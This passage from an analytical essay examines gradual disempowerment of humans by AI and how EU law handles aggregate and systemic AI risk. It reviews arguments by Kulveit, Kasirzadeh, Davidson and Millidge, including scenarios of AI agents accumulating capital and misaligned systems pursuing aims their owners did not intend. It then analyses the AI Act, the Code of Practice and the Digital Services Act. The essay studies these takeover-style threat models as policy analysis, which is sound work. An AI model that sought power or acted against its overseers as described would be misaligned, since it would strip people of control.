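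Governments need people's taxes. They also need soldiers, police officers and officials, who can refuse orders, and even a dictator needs people to staff the security services. Kulveit and colleagues attribute public education and wider political rights partly to states' need for skilled workers and motivated armies.

Culture depends on people more loosely. Harmful ideas can spread for a long time, but an idea that destroys the community holding it tends to disappear with that community. This limit would weaken if AI systems could produce, pass on and select ideas among themselves.

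### Why each replacement makes sense

The next step in the argument is that competition rewards replacing people. Suppose ten insurers use AI to assess claims and have employees check every assessment, which makes up 4% of their costs. The AI becomes so accurate that the checks rarely change anything. One insurer drops them and lowers its premiums. The others can do the same or lose customers. If one keeps its checks on principle, they will cover fewer claims as its customers leave.

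A company can also copy a trained model far faster than it can train an employee, and it pays no minimum wage or social security contributions for it. Automation can speed up because people expect it, too. If students think a job will disappear, fewer of them train for it, and employers who can't find skilled staff have another reason to automate.

Workers replaced by earlier machines moved on to other tasks. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could be different because it may come to outperform people at almost all mental work, including the new jobs that automation creates. Their argument depends heavily on this premise, because if people kept an advantage in even a modest set of important jobs, institutions would still need them.

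### From less needed to less powerful

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who are needed less will have less influence. A strike achieves little if the employer can run the business without the strikers. The closest existing comparison is a "rentier state", which gets most of its revenue from sources such as oil rather than from taxing its citizens. Its government can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and has less reason to listen to everyone else.

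The comparison supports the argument only up to a point. Norway found oil and remained a democracy, which suggests that strong institutions can outlast a government's need for its citizens' money. But Norway still needed its citizens as workers, officials and soldiers. No country has yet been able to do without people in these roles, so no historical case tests the argument directly.

Finally, Kulveit and colleagues argue that one institution might fail to correct another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government responds by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. This solves the immediate problem of poverty, but people now depend on the government for their living, and it no longer depends on their taxes. They call this shifting the burden. Companies that grow rich from AI can also spend money on lobbying and influencing public opinion.

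In what the paper calls relative disempowerment, people become richer and may enjoy better public services, but control a shrinking share of the economy and have less say in how society develops. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get food, energy or land because AI-run businesses can pay more for the same resources. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent the process.

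### Gradual damage and sudden collapse

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes another way lesser harms could lead to a catastrophe. In its "accumulative" account, a series of smaller disruptions gradually weakens society until a further shock, which it could once have survived, causes an irreversible collapse. Most writing on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin) instead imagines one decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI.

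She compares this to climate change, where each emission is minor but the total can push the climate past a tipping point. In her scenario, set in 2040, fake videos and personalised propaganda have made it very hard to know what is true. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids. Governments watch their citizens closely, and citizens trust them less. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to solve.

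The danger in Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is that institutions break down, whereas Kulveit and colleagues warn that institutions may work extremely well but no longer serve people. Warning signs such as blackouts, fraud and falling trust would therefore support Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, while gradual disempowerment could coincide with rapid growth and low crime.

The 2040 scenario shows how the harms could interact, but includes no estimate of how likely they are to do so. It also includes crime and other deliberate misuse, so only part of it concerns the cumulative effects of lawful uses.

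### Would people still own the machines?

Tom Davidson doubts that disempowerment would affect everyone. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that people would still own the companies, land and computers even if nobody earned a wage. All the income would go to these human owners unless AI systems earned wages, which governments could tax. Consumers with money could also refuse to pay for culture that harms them.

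Davidson accepts that a small group might end up with most of the wealth and power. But he doubts that the leaders of powerful countries and AI companies would lose control as well, unless their AI systems were misaligned, meaning that they pursued aims their owners did not want. Leaders with honest AI advisers would learn about the danger, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. He guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

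The essay *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, by Beren Millidge, compares today's owners of capital to European aristocrats, who owned most of the land and controlled politics before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats should have been well placed to finance the new factories and railways, but within 100 to 200 years they had lost their dominance. New kinds of assets had become the most valuable, and much of the growth came from new firms that were difficult to invest in early. Millidge expects AI agents to accumulate their own capital in a similar way, because owners rarely capture all the value that a new technology creates.

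The comparison is less decisive than it looks. The aristocrats lost ground to other people who could legally own property, which AI systems today cannot do. Readers of the essay also noted that the nobility's heirs are still rich on average. One reader argued that aristocrats whose workers and managers had all been devoted to enriching them would probably have kept their share, which is roughly the position of people with well-aligned AI.

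If people's share of all wealth shrank by 1% a year, it would take 69 years to halve, but at 10% a year it would take less than seven. Neither side offers evidence for any particular rate.

Davidson's objection is not very comforting for most people, because someone who lives on wages and owns little would lose influence whether the power went to AI systems or to a few hundred shareholders.

### Votes, protest and time to respond

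*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal form for AI agents, answers the worry about disempowerment by noting that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that elections could continue but have less effect. If politicians rely on AI to advise them on laws, draft them and explain existing ones, voters can replace the politicians without changing much.

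AI could also make governments easier for citizens to control. Davidson suggests giving every citizen an AI that represents their political interests, which could, for example, go through a 900-page budget that few voters would read. He also thinks that handing decisions to a well-aligned AI could be good, because people are often selfish and make mistakes. Whether this helps depends on whose interests the AI serves. A government's own system might work well for the government but be of little use to someone challenging a government decision.

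Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different objection to both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh. In their scenarios, each change reinforces the next, while opposition hardly appears. Jedlička expects people to notice what is happening, argue about it and organise against it. Their resistance could slow or reverse the process. It could also cause serious conflict before AI can replace most workers, simply because people expect AI to do so.

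Recent law gives some support to both views. New York and Colorado passed laws to address the risks, but RealPage then challenged New York's law on rent-setting software in court, and Colorado's legislators removed the main duties from their own act.

Davidson also argues that a gradual process leaves time to understand the problem and use better AI to solve it. This is a good reason to worry less about gradual disempowerment than about a sudden takeover, if people can still reverse course when they recognise the danger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Dependence on AI does not by itself meet this test, since people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules.

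None of these arguments includes a timetable. Kasirzadeh describes the time axis in her diagram as purely illustrative, and Kulveit and colleagues give no date by which their predictions should come true. This makes the predictions hard to refute. They would be easier to judge if researchers agreed in advance on what to measure.

### Measuring how much people have delegated

The usual figures count the organisations that use AI, which is a poor measure of how much they delegate to it. A firm that uses a chatbot to correct its emails counts the same as one that lets AI choose its suppliers.

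Kulveit and colleagues suggest more direct measures. For the economy, these include the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision, and the share of output that goes to AI rather than to workers or owners of other capital. For culture, they propose tracking how much popular content people create themselves and how common close relationships with AI become.

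Even a direct count of decisions could mislead, because a person may formally make a decision that software has largely settled. The casino-hotels in Atlantic City, for example, had the final say over their room rates but allegedly accepted most of the software's recommendations. A high acceptance rate might mean that people have stopped checking, or that they check and find the advice good. An employer could test which is true by occasionally inserting a clearly wrong recommendation and seeing whether anyone rejects it.

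It also matters whether people could take the work back. Suppose 5% of the experienced workers in an occupation leave each year and employers stop training new ones. After 14 years about half of them remain. If employers then change their minds and training takes five years, the number falls to 38% of the original before the first new workers are ready. As with the benefits office that stopped training caseworkers, yearly reviews of the AI's performance would not show this decline.

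## What a review of a single use can detect

The EU AI Act's high-risk review, which will not apply before December 2027, collects much more information than a yearly check of an AI system's performance. Four of its duties could plausibly reveal an aggregate harm: managing risk, assessing the effect on fundamental rights, monitoring systems after sale and reporting serious incidents.

### What providers and deployers have to record

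Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to identify the foreseeable risks that its system can pose to health, safety or fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the system against measures and thresholds it chose in advance. The vendor of a credit-scoring tool might record how often the tool rejects people who would have repaid, but it does not have to find out whether rival tools reject the same people.

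The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or development, or by giving technical information. That excludes most risks arising from what other companies do, but perhaps not the risk of many companies depending on the same foundation model, because choosing the model is a design decision. To reduce this risk, however, the provider would need to know which models its competitors use.

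Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. These are public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score borrowers or to price life and health insurance. The supermarket that bought the hiring tool would be exempt. A bank would have to describe how it will use its scoring tool, how often and for how long. It would also have to describe whom the tool could affect, how it might harm them, how staff will oversee it and what the bank will do if something goes wrong. None of these requirements covers other banks or a model they share.

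In similar cases, a bank may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the tool's provider, so ten banks with the same vendor could submit almost the same text. Each must send its results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. An official there could notice the repetition, although Article 27 doesn't require anyone to look for it. The amended text in RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* also lets banks refer to parts of their data protection assessments instead of repeating them, which could make the files harder to compare.

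The monitoring duty comes closest to covering aggregate harm. Article 72 requires providers to collect data on their systems' performance throughout their use and, "where relevant", to analyse how they interact with other AI systems. Recital 155 extends this analysis to other devices and software. A vendor might check, for example, whether its hiring tool favours CVs that applicants wrote with a particular chatbot. But the analysis would miss two hiring tools that reject the same applicant because they share a model, since the tools do not interact.

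If a vendor has the decisions of its hundreds of customers, it could count the applicants that all those customers reject. But the monitoring is meant to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, none of which limits how many employers may reject the same person.

### Which incidents providers have to report

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. Serious incidents include deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. One aim of reporting is to help authorities spot "potentially harmful patterns" early, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025).

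Under the same guidance, providers would report a breach of fundamental rights only if it interfered with those rights significantly and on a large scale, so many of the small cases that make up a pattern would go unreported. The Commission wants to keep authorities from receiving too many reports that require no action.

Providers must report a "widespread infringement" within two days. The conduct must break EU law and qualify as a serious incident, so the category doesn't cover a hundred companies that each act lawfully. One of the definition's two versions also requires the same operator to have acted in at least three member states.

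The draft guidance also treats an incident as the cause of a harm only if the harm would probably not have occurred without it. Suppose 20 clinics use triage software from different vendors, and all 20 systems wrongly send patients to the same emergency department on one night. If the patients from any 15 clinics would have overwhelmed the department, removing one vendor's error would not have prevented the harm, so on a strict reading none of the vendors would have an incident to report.

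### One hundred identical files

Suppose a regulator holds compliance files for 100 deployments, and each file correctly gives a 1% chance of failure per year. The wording of the files can be the same in both columns of this table.

| | Failures are independent | All failures share one cause |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given deployment fails | 1% | 1% |
| Average number of failures per year | 1 | 1 |
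| Chance of a year without any failure | 37% | 99% |
| Chance that ten or more fail in one year | One in 13 million | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 fail in one year | One in 10²⁰⁰ | 1% |

The files are also consistent with a third possibility, that exactly one deployment fails each year and each is equally likely to be the one. The figure in every file would still be 1%, but no two deployments would ever fail in the same year. The 100 deployments can't all fail together more often than any one of them fails, so the files show only that the chance of them all failing together is between zero and 1%. As with the two banks that had the same mortgages, testing each deployment more thoroughly would make the 1% figures more reliable without narrowing that range.

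The risk of many systems failing together can rise even when the review of each use shows an improvement. Suppose 100 hospitals use different systems that each fail independently in 2% of years, and all of them switch to a single shared system that fails everywhere at once in 1% of years. The average number of hospital failures falls from two a year to one, but the chance that all the hospitals fail in the same year rises from almost zero to 1%. The switch is still an improvement if the harm depends only on the number of failures, but it may not be if simultaneous failures do extra damage, for example because patients cannot go to another hospital.

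### Two hundred small harms

A review can miss an aggregate harm even without correlated failures. Suppose 200 uses each cause one unit of harm, and a regulator investigates any use that causes 50 or more. The total harm is 200 units, four times the threshold, but the regulator investigates nothing. If the threshold were lowered to one, the regulator would investigate all 200 uses, but stopping any one of them would remove only 0.5% of the harm, and its provider could reasonably object to being singled out.

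The draft incident guidance has a threshold of this kind, under which damage to property is serious only if it exceeds 5% of the purchase price. Suppose an AI safety component causes €40 of wear in each of a million boilers that cost €2,000 each. The total damage is €40 million, but the damage to each boiler is 2% of its price. According to a footnote, assessors should consider the scale and scope of a harm as well as its monetary value. This might let them count the boilers together, but the guidance doesn't explain how to reconcile the footnote with the 5% minimum.

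### How far use-level review can go

Reviewing single uses still reduces aggregate risk. If reviewers cut each deployment's failure rate from 1% to 0.2%, the upper limit on the chance that all 100 fail together also falls to 0.2%. If they halve the harm from each of the 200 uses, the total harm also halves. They can do this without knowing anything about the other uses.

Authorities can also pool incident reports. National authorities must report every serious incident to the Commission, whether or not they have acted on it. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), some providers will instead report directly to the Commission's AI Office, mainly when the same company developed both the foundation model and the product. The Commission should therefore receive reports from the whole EU, and could sort them by foundation model if the reports identify it.

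The Commission's collection of incident reports would still have gaps. Financial firms report major IT failures under a separate law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, and must also report an incident under the AI Act only if it involves fundamental rights, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. Medical devices have a similar exception. If one foundation model failed in a bank, a clinic and a recruitment agency on the same day, the reports could go to three different authorities, and some might never reach the Commission.

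Pooled reports also reveal little about a rare shared failure until it happens. If all 100 deployments share one cause of failure with a 1% yearly chance, there is a 90% chance that none will fail in ten years. If they failed independently at the same rate, that chance would be about one in 23,000. An analyst who trusted the 1% figures could treat ten years without a failure as evidence of a shared cause, but most people would probably conclude that the systems were safer than the files suggested.

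A more direct method is to have every assessor name the foundation model, its version and the company that hosts it. If the answers matched in 60 of 100 files, the authority would know which model and host to examine. The European Commission could still add this question to its forms. Its draft template for the fundamental rights assessment follows the list in Article 27 and is open for comment until 15 January 2027, according to *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. A template for monitoring plans is due by 2 September 2027.

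Some deployers won't know the answers, and shared suppliers are an imperfect guide to shared errors. For example, a question about suppliers would not have revealed that the Google and Writer models made nearly identical mistakes. To find such an overlap, an authority would have to run the same test cases through each product and keep the result for every case, because an error rate alone does not show which cases a product got wrong.

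### How environmental law adds projects together

Environmental law has dealt with similar problems for decades. The EU's directive on environmental impact assessment requires governments to assess large projects, such as motorways and oil refineries, before permitting them. Many smaller projects need an assessment only if they are likely to have significant effects. When authorities examine such a project individually, they must consider how its effects combine with those of other existing or approved projects. If the project needs a full assessment, the developer's report must cover these combined effects too.

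In 1999 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Ireland in a case that closely resembles the example of the 200 uses. Ireland required an assessment for peat extraction only on sites of 50 hectares or more. Machines had made small-scale extraction much more intensive, and valuable bogs were disappearing, but no peat project had undergone an assessment. The Court held that a country can't use size alone to decide which projects need an assessment if this exempts many small projects that together have significant effects.

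Broader US regulations, issued in 1978 under the National Environmental Policy Act, required federal agencies to consider a decision's effects together with those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever was responsible for them. The regulations stated that serious damage could come from "individually minor but collectively significant actions".

The first Trump administration removed this definition in 2020, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. In February 2025 the White House's Council on Environmental Quality announced that it was repealing all its regulations under the act, effective in April. The council told agencies that the act itself doesn't use the term "cumulative effects". Agencies still have to consider the reasonably foreseeable effects of their own decisions, some of which may be cumulative.

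The Supreme Court narrowed the duty further in May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The case concerned an 88-mile railway in Utah that would carry crude oil. The government's assessment was more than 3,600 pages long, but a lower court had found it inadequate, partly because it did not fully examine the drilling and refining that the railway might encourage. The Supreme Court ruled that the agency did not have to assess these separate projects, which it had no power to regulate.

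### Why cumulative assessments are difficult

The Utah assessment shows that such studies can become long and that an agency may be able to do little with the results. Assessors must also decide which other projects to count. If they look only a kilometre downstream or two years ahead, the combined effect may seem small. If they treat an already polluted river as normal, every new factory seems to add very little.

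Developers may not know about one another's plans. The EU directive therefore requires authorities to share relevant information they hold with developers where necessary. California's environmental law lets assessors either list the other projects or use the forecasts in an official regional plan.

A developer can also argue that its contribution is trivial compared with the total. A California court rejected this argument in 1990, in a case about a coal-fired power plant in Hanford. The plant's assessment had treated its emissions as insignificant because other sources in the region emitted far more. The court reasoned that a small addition can matter more when existing pollution is worse.

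### What would carry over to AI

The Hanford court's reasoning applies well to shared models. If most employers in an industry already use one model to screen applicants, a regulator should look more closely when another employer adopts it, even though one more employer adds little to the total.

A 1997 handbook from the Council on Environmental Quality also advises assessors to start with the affected resource, such as a river, and work back to everything that affects it. For AI, an assessor could start with nurses looking for work in one city and ask how many of its hospitals use the same model. The hospitals could answer only if they knew which model their vendors used, so the EU rule that authorities share what they know would help here too.

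Other parts would transfer less well. A quarry stays where it is, but a vendor can change its foundation model in a week, so an accurate assessment could be wrong within months. Article 27 requires deployers to update their assessments when an item on its list changes, but the list does not include a competitor's decision to adopt the same model. Inspectors can measure the pollution in a river directly, whereas researchers still disagree about how to measure monoculture.

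Environmental law divides this task between developers and public authorities. A separate EU directive from 2001 requires the authorities to assess the combined effects of many of their own plans, such as a regional waste or transport plan, before developers apply to build individual projects. A labour or financial authority could similarly assess how an entire sector uses AI and give the results to the companies that must review individual systems.

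## Systemic risk in the EU AI Act

An authority that assesses a whole sector may find a fault in a shared model, but usually only the model's provider can fix it. The AI Act gives some providers duties that apply to the model itself, whatever its customers use it for. One good review of a model could in principle protect every employer, clinic and bank that depends on it. The scope of these duties depends mainly on how the Act defines systemic risk.

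### The definition in Article 3(65)

Under the AI Act, a risk is systemic only if it meets three conditions. It must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the supply chain.

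High-impact capabilities are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises as models improve. The condition that a risk can spread along the supply chain is easier to meet. If forty transcription products use a model that confuses two drug names, the error has already spread to all forty, whereas an error in one vendor's own code would affect only that vendor's customers.

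The market condition is harder to interpret. Hacker and colleagues point out that large-scale discrimination violates people's dignity, but its effect on markets may be indirect. On a purely economic reading, someone would have to show, for example, that biased hiring tools keep people out of the jobs that suit them best. They prefer to count fundamental rights as part of the EU market, because EU law treats those rights as a foundation of that market.

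In finance, systemic risk means the risk that a system stops working, but none of the Act's conditions requires this. A model that helps criminals break into computers can qualify as a systemic risk under the Act even if every market keeps functioning. A flaw that makes ten lenders reject the same good applicants may not count if older and weaker models have it too.

Recital 110, which explains the category, is broader. It mentions harmful bias and an event that starts a chain reaction affecting a whole city or field of activity. It also describes systemic risks as growing with a model's capabilities and reach. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles.

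### Which models the category covers

Under Article 51, a general-purpose AI model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes high-impact capabilities when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold, while training it on 17 trillion would exceed it.

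The European Commission can change the threshold as technology improves, and in 2026 it described the threshold as "currently under review". Hacker and colleagues note that more efficient training has weakened the link between computing power and capability. A fixed threshold also doesn't measure how deeply a model is embedded in hospitals or banks.

When the European Commission decides whether to designate a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk, it must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII. Five concern the model itself: its parameters, its training data, the computing power used to train it, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its performance on tests, including its autonomy and access to tools. The Commission says autonomy and tool use can be decisive for the models behind AI agents.

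The remaining two criteria are the number of registered end users and whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market. The Act presumes such an impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. This presumption settles only that criterion, so a model that passes the threshold does not enter the category automatically. The Commission still has to decide that its overall impact is equivalent to that of a model with high-impact capabilities.

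It is unclear whether reach alone could place a model in the systemic-risk category. Recital 111 treats a significant market impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities, and the European Commission describes systemic risks as coming from the most advanced models "or from other models that have an equivalent impact". But Article 3(65) includes high-impact capabilities in its definition of systemic risk, and Hacker and colleagues conclude that a model cannot qualify without them. The Commission does not appear to have announced any designation based on reach, so no court has had to choose between these readings.

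### What Article 55 requires

Companies whose models fall into the category have four main duties under Article 55. They must:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial tests, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce possible systemic risks at EU level, whether these come from the model's development, its release or its use;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
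- protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack.

The duty to assess risks from a model's use is the most relevant to aggregate harm. A vendor checks its own hiring tool, but the company behind the model has to consider risks across the whole EU, which could include the same error appearing in many vendors' tools. However, the duty covers only risks that meet the Act's definition of systemic risk.

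### The Code of Practice

Article 55 does not specify how to assess these risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts completed in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. A provider that does not sign must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, as the Act defines it, and does not cover products built on those models.

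Signatories must always assess four risks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University: the misuse of a model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; people losing control of a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who led the drafting said the chapter was for providers of the most advanced models, such as OpenAI's o3.

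Other risks can qualify as systemic through a separate process. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that a signatory to the Code lists risks of five broad types: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The signatory then has to judge which of them are systemic under the Act. Besides the conditions of Article 3(65), the Code lists characteristics that make a risk more likely to qualify, such as dependence on a model's reach, compounding effects, harm that is hard to reverse, and speed.

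The third draft was weaker on this point. Röttger and colleagues reported that it listed risks to democracy and non-discrimination only as "other types of risks for potential consideration". The final Code requires providers to consider all five types. Its appendix also names discriminatory bias and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) as possible sources of risk.

A shared hiring error could therefore appear on a provider's list under fundamental rights. But the provider first decides whether the error qualifies, and deciding that it does would create more work. Hacker and colleagues doubt that providers and the AI Office will pay much attention to such risks, because the Code concentrates on its four specified risks.

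Commitment 8 of the Code also requires each provider to decide who in the company oversees, owns and monitors its systemic risks, and who independently checks that work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how to do this. The commitment divides responsibility within each company, so if three companies' models make the same mistake, each company may have someone in charge of its own model, but nobody has to compare the models.

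### What "specific" could mean

Hacker and colleagues judge whether a risk is systemic by its scale, whether it harms society beyond the sum of individual injuries, whether the damage can be undone, and how unpredictably it could spread. None of these criteria depends on a model being new or powerful. A fairly ordinary model can do serious damage at any of the four levels they describe, which range from a single widely shared model to one inside an institution. An image generator inside a social network can spread abuse quickly, as happened when Grok produced sexualised images of real people on X. A crime-prediction system inside a police force can keep sending officers to the same neighbourhoods because of biased old records.

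The Act requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, which could exclude many risks that accumulate from individually lawful uses. Hacker and colleagues consider three ways to read this requirement.

Under a strict reading, a whole category of risk, such as disinformation, would meet the requirement only if it existed solely in the most advanced models. This would exclude far too much, because older models can also write disinformation or help with a cyberattack.

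On a loose reading, a risk is "specific to" high-impact capabilities if it comes from something advanced models can do, even if other models can do it too. Writing text would count, so discrimination and hallucinations could easily qualify as systemic risks. Hacker and colleagues would like this result but think a narrower reading fits the law better. The Act measures high-impact capabilities by benchmarks and computing power, and the Commission's guidelines do not treat ordinary text generation as a high-impact capability.

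They conclude that the best reading compares levels of risk, so a risk is specific to the most advanced models if its probability multiplied by its severity is significantly higher for them than for weaker ones. Suppose the expected harm from cyberattacks is 10 units a year with an older model and 40 with a new one. That risk is specific because it increases with the new model. If wrongful rejections of job applicants cause 100 units of expected harm a year with either model, that risk is not specific, even though the harm is greater.

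Hallucinations are an awkward case. Hacker and colleagues cite research in which the hallucination rate fell from 40% for GPT-3.5 to 29% for GPT-4. These models are old, but if newer models keep making fewer false statements, the risk looks less specific to them. The risk could still rise if people trust newer models more. For example, if users acted on 10% of the older model's false statements and 20% of the newer one's, the share of answers that mislead someone into acting would rise from 4% to 5.8%.

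Hacker and colleagues think large-scale discrimination does qualify as a systemic risk, although they call the evidence on model size and bias mixed. Some studies find that training reduces explicit bias in larger models, while others find that implicit bias grows with model size. They add that people use advanced models more widely and trust them more. The evidence on implicit bias fits the legal test. The point about wide use is weaker, because an older model can be just as widely used.

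They also object that a model could leave the category just because a better one appears, even if its users and faults stay the same. The computing threshold limits this problem. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is still presumed to have high-impact capabilities as it ages, unless the Commission raises the threshold or accepts that the presumption no longer fits. But the risks could still stop being specific to the most advanced models.

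### The comparison with the Digital Services Act

The EU also uses the term "systemic risk" in the Digital Services Act (DSA), its main law on online platforms. Hacker and colleagues argue that this older law identifies systemic risks better than the AI Act does.

| | AI Act | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duties | Providers of general-purpose AI models in the category | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |
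| How the risk spreads | From a model into the products built on it | Among the users of a service |
| Must the risk be specific to the most advanced technology? | Yes | No |
| Must it affect the EU market? | Yes | No |
| Is discrimination a named risk? | Not among the Code's four specified risks | Yes |

The Digital Services Act (DSA) doesn't define systemic risk, but it lists four groups of risks that very large platforms must assess: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to public debate, elections and public security; and harm to public health, children and people's wellbeing. A platform must assess these risks even if smaller or older platforms cause the same harm.

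The open list has also drawn criticism. Scholars cited by Hacker and colleagues complain that without a definition, the meaning of systemic risk depends on political pressure and negotiation with the platforms. One of them, Palumbo, worries about how much political discretion such vague terms give officials.

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT under the DSA and gave OpenAI until the end of November to comply (Stanciuc 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). OpenAI therefore has to consider whether ChatGPT's answers could affect elections or discriminate. This would include the effect of a slight political slant that adds up over millions of conversations.

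But the DSA would not cover a hiring tool that uses the same OpenAI model through the API, because the tool is neither an online platform nor a search engine. The DSA is better than the AI Act at naming harms, but it does little about errors that spread from a model into many separate products.

If a company builds a model into a very large online platform and manages its risks under the Digital Services Act (DSA), Recital 118 of the AI Act presumes that it has also met the corresponding duties under the AI Act, unless significant risks appear that the DSA does not cover. Hacker and colleagues think this presumption works only if the company assesses the model and the platform together. A test of an image generator shows what it can produce, but not how far a recommendation algorithm will spread the results.

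### The case for a narrow category

Severity is one reason to focus on the most advanced models. Röttger and colleagues expect wide use by itself to do less severe harm than dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon. If a regulator can examine only a few dangers thoroughly, it makes sense to start with those that could kill many people and that nobody could reverse.

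A narrow category also gives companies more certainty. A developer can estimate how much computing power a training run will use before it starts, but cannot know how many people will use the model two years later. If a duty depended on reach, a small company with little experience of risk management could become subject to it when its product suddenly became popular.

The Commission also has limited resources. Its unit for evaluating models had 36 staff shortly before the Commission's enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Röttger and colleagues note that supervising widely used models would require expertise in bias and social effects as well as security. They also warn that some governments treat bias as a political issue, so focusing on it could make the law more contentious.

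Hacker and colleagues accept that such reasons can justify limiting who has duties under Article 55, but they object to writing the limit into the definition of systemic risk. They would define systemic risk by its harm and state separately which providers must manage it, for example those above a certain computing threshold or company size. They would also remove the condition about the EU market.

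If the Commission kept the 10²⁵ threshold but adopted the broader definition, the same companies would have duties, but they would have to assess shared hiring errors even if older models made the same errors. The argument about small companies would not apply to this change because it would add no new companies, but the argument about limited staff still would, since the AI Office would have to check the extra assessments.

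### Measuring reach by counting users

To use reach as a criterion, the Commission would need reliable figures. Röttger and colleagues propose that every company offering a general-purpose model to more than a minimum number of users should report each month how many people used each model. The company might be the model's developer, a cloud service that resells it or a vendor with its own product. The Commission would add up the figures for each model and treat reach as relevant above a second threshold, probably in the millions.

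A person would count as a user only after sending more than a set number of requests in a month, which would exclude someone who tried the model once. For websites without registration, companies would count IP addresses. Röttger and colleagues rejected surveys because most people do not know which model they are using. They also rejected downloads, news coverage and online searches, which measure a model's fame better than its use.

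Suppose 3 million people in the EU use a model in its developer's chatbot, and 4,000 businesses buy access through the API. One of those businesses sells a hiring tool that 6,000 recruiters use. The developer reports 3,004,000 users and the hiring-tool vendor reports 6,000, for a total of 3,010,000. This total includes both the vendor, as a customer of the developer, and the vendor's own users, but Röttger and colleagues expect such double counting to be negligible.

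If those recruiters use the tool to rank 2 million applicants, the total stays the same. Röttger and colleagues exclude people who only receive a model's decisions or read its output, because otherwise almost every internet user would count as reached by every major model. That exclusion suits the risk they have in mind, which is chatbots influencing their users, but in hiring and lending it leaves out the people whom a shared error would harm.

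The proposal also doesn't account for where people use a model. If 200 engineers rely on a model to run power stations, its reach is 200, even though a fault could cut off electricity to millions of homes. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge this alternative idea of reach but set it aside, along with the effects of AI use in general, such as disruption to the labour market, because the Act regulates specific models.

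Counting each model separately could also miss a company's total influence. Suppose the threshold is 5 million users and a company has 12 million, divided equally among three separately trained models with the same political slant. Each model would have 4 million users and fall below the threshold, although the slant would affect all 12 million.

Still, the count would improve on Annex XIII's threshold of 10,000 business users, under which a vendor that serves 6,000 employers might appear as a single business user of the model. Röttger and colleagues would also require the vendor to report its own users. They do not say whether the Act already allows the Commission to demand such reports.

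### A hiring error, a pricing vendor and an older model

Suppose 200 hiring tools use one of the most advanced models, and all undervalue applicants who have spent years caring for relatives. The model's provider has duties under Article 55, and the error clearly spreads along the supply chain. It may also affect fundamental rights, since most of these applicants are probably women. It is unclear whether the risk is specific to advanced models.

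Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their mistakes. This could help to show that the risk is higher for the most advanced models, if shared rejections also became more common as models improved. But accurate models are wrong less often, so the total number of shared rejections might fall. If the excluded applicants had nothing in common except the model's mistake, it would also be harder to find a violation of their rights.

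Software that only recommends rents, such as RealPage's, cannot competently perform a wide range of tasks, so it is not a general-purpose AI model and the Act's systemic-risk rules do not apply to it. A vendor that built such software on Claude would not normally become a provider of the model either, since the European Commission's *General FAQ* states that even firms that modify a model become providers only in exceptional cases.

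Anthropic would have duties under the Act for Claude, and if Claude tended to keep prices high, that could plainly affect the EU market. But in experiments, very simple learning algorithms have also set prices above the competitive level. Unless advanced models made the problem significantly worse, the risk would not be specific enough to them to count as systemic, and customers who overpaid would have to rely on competition law.

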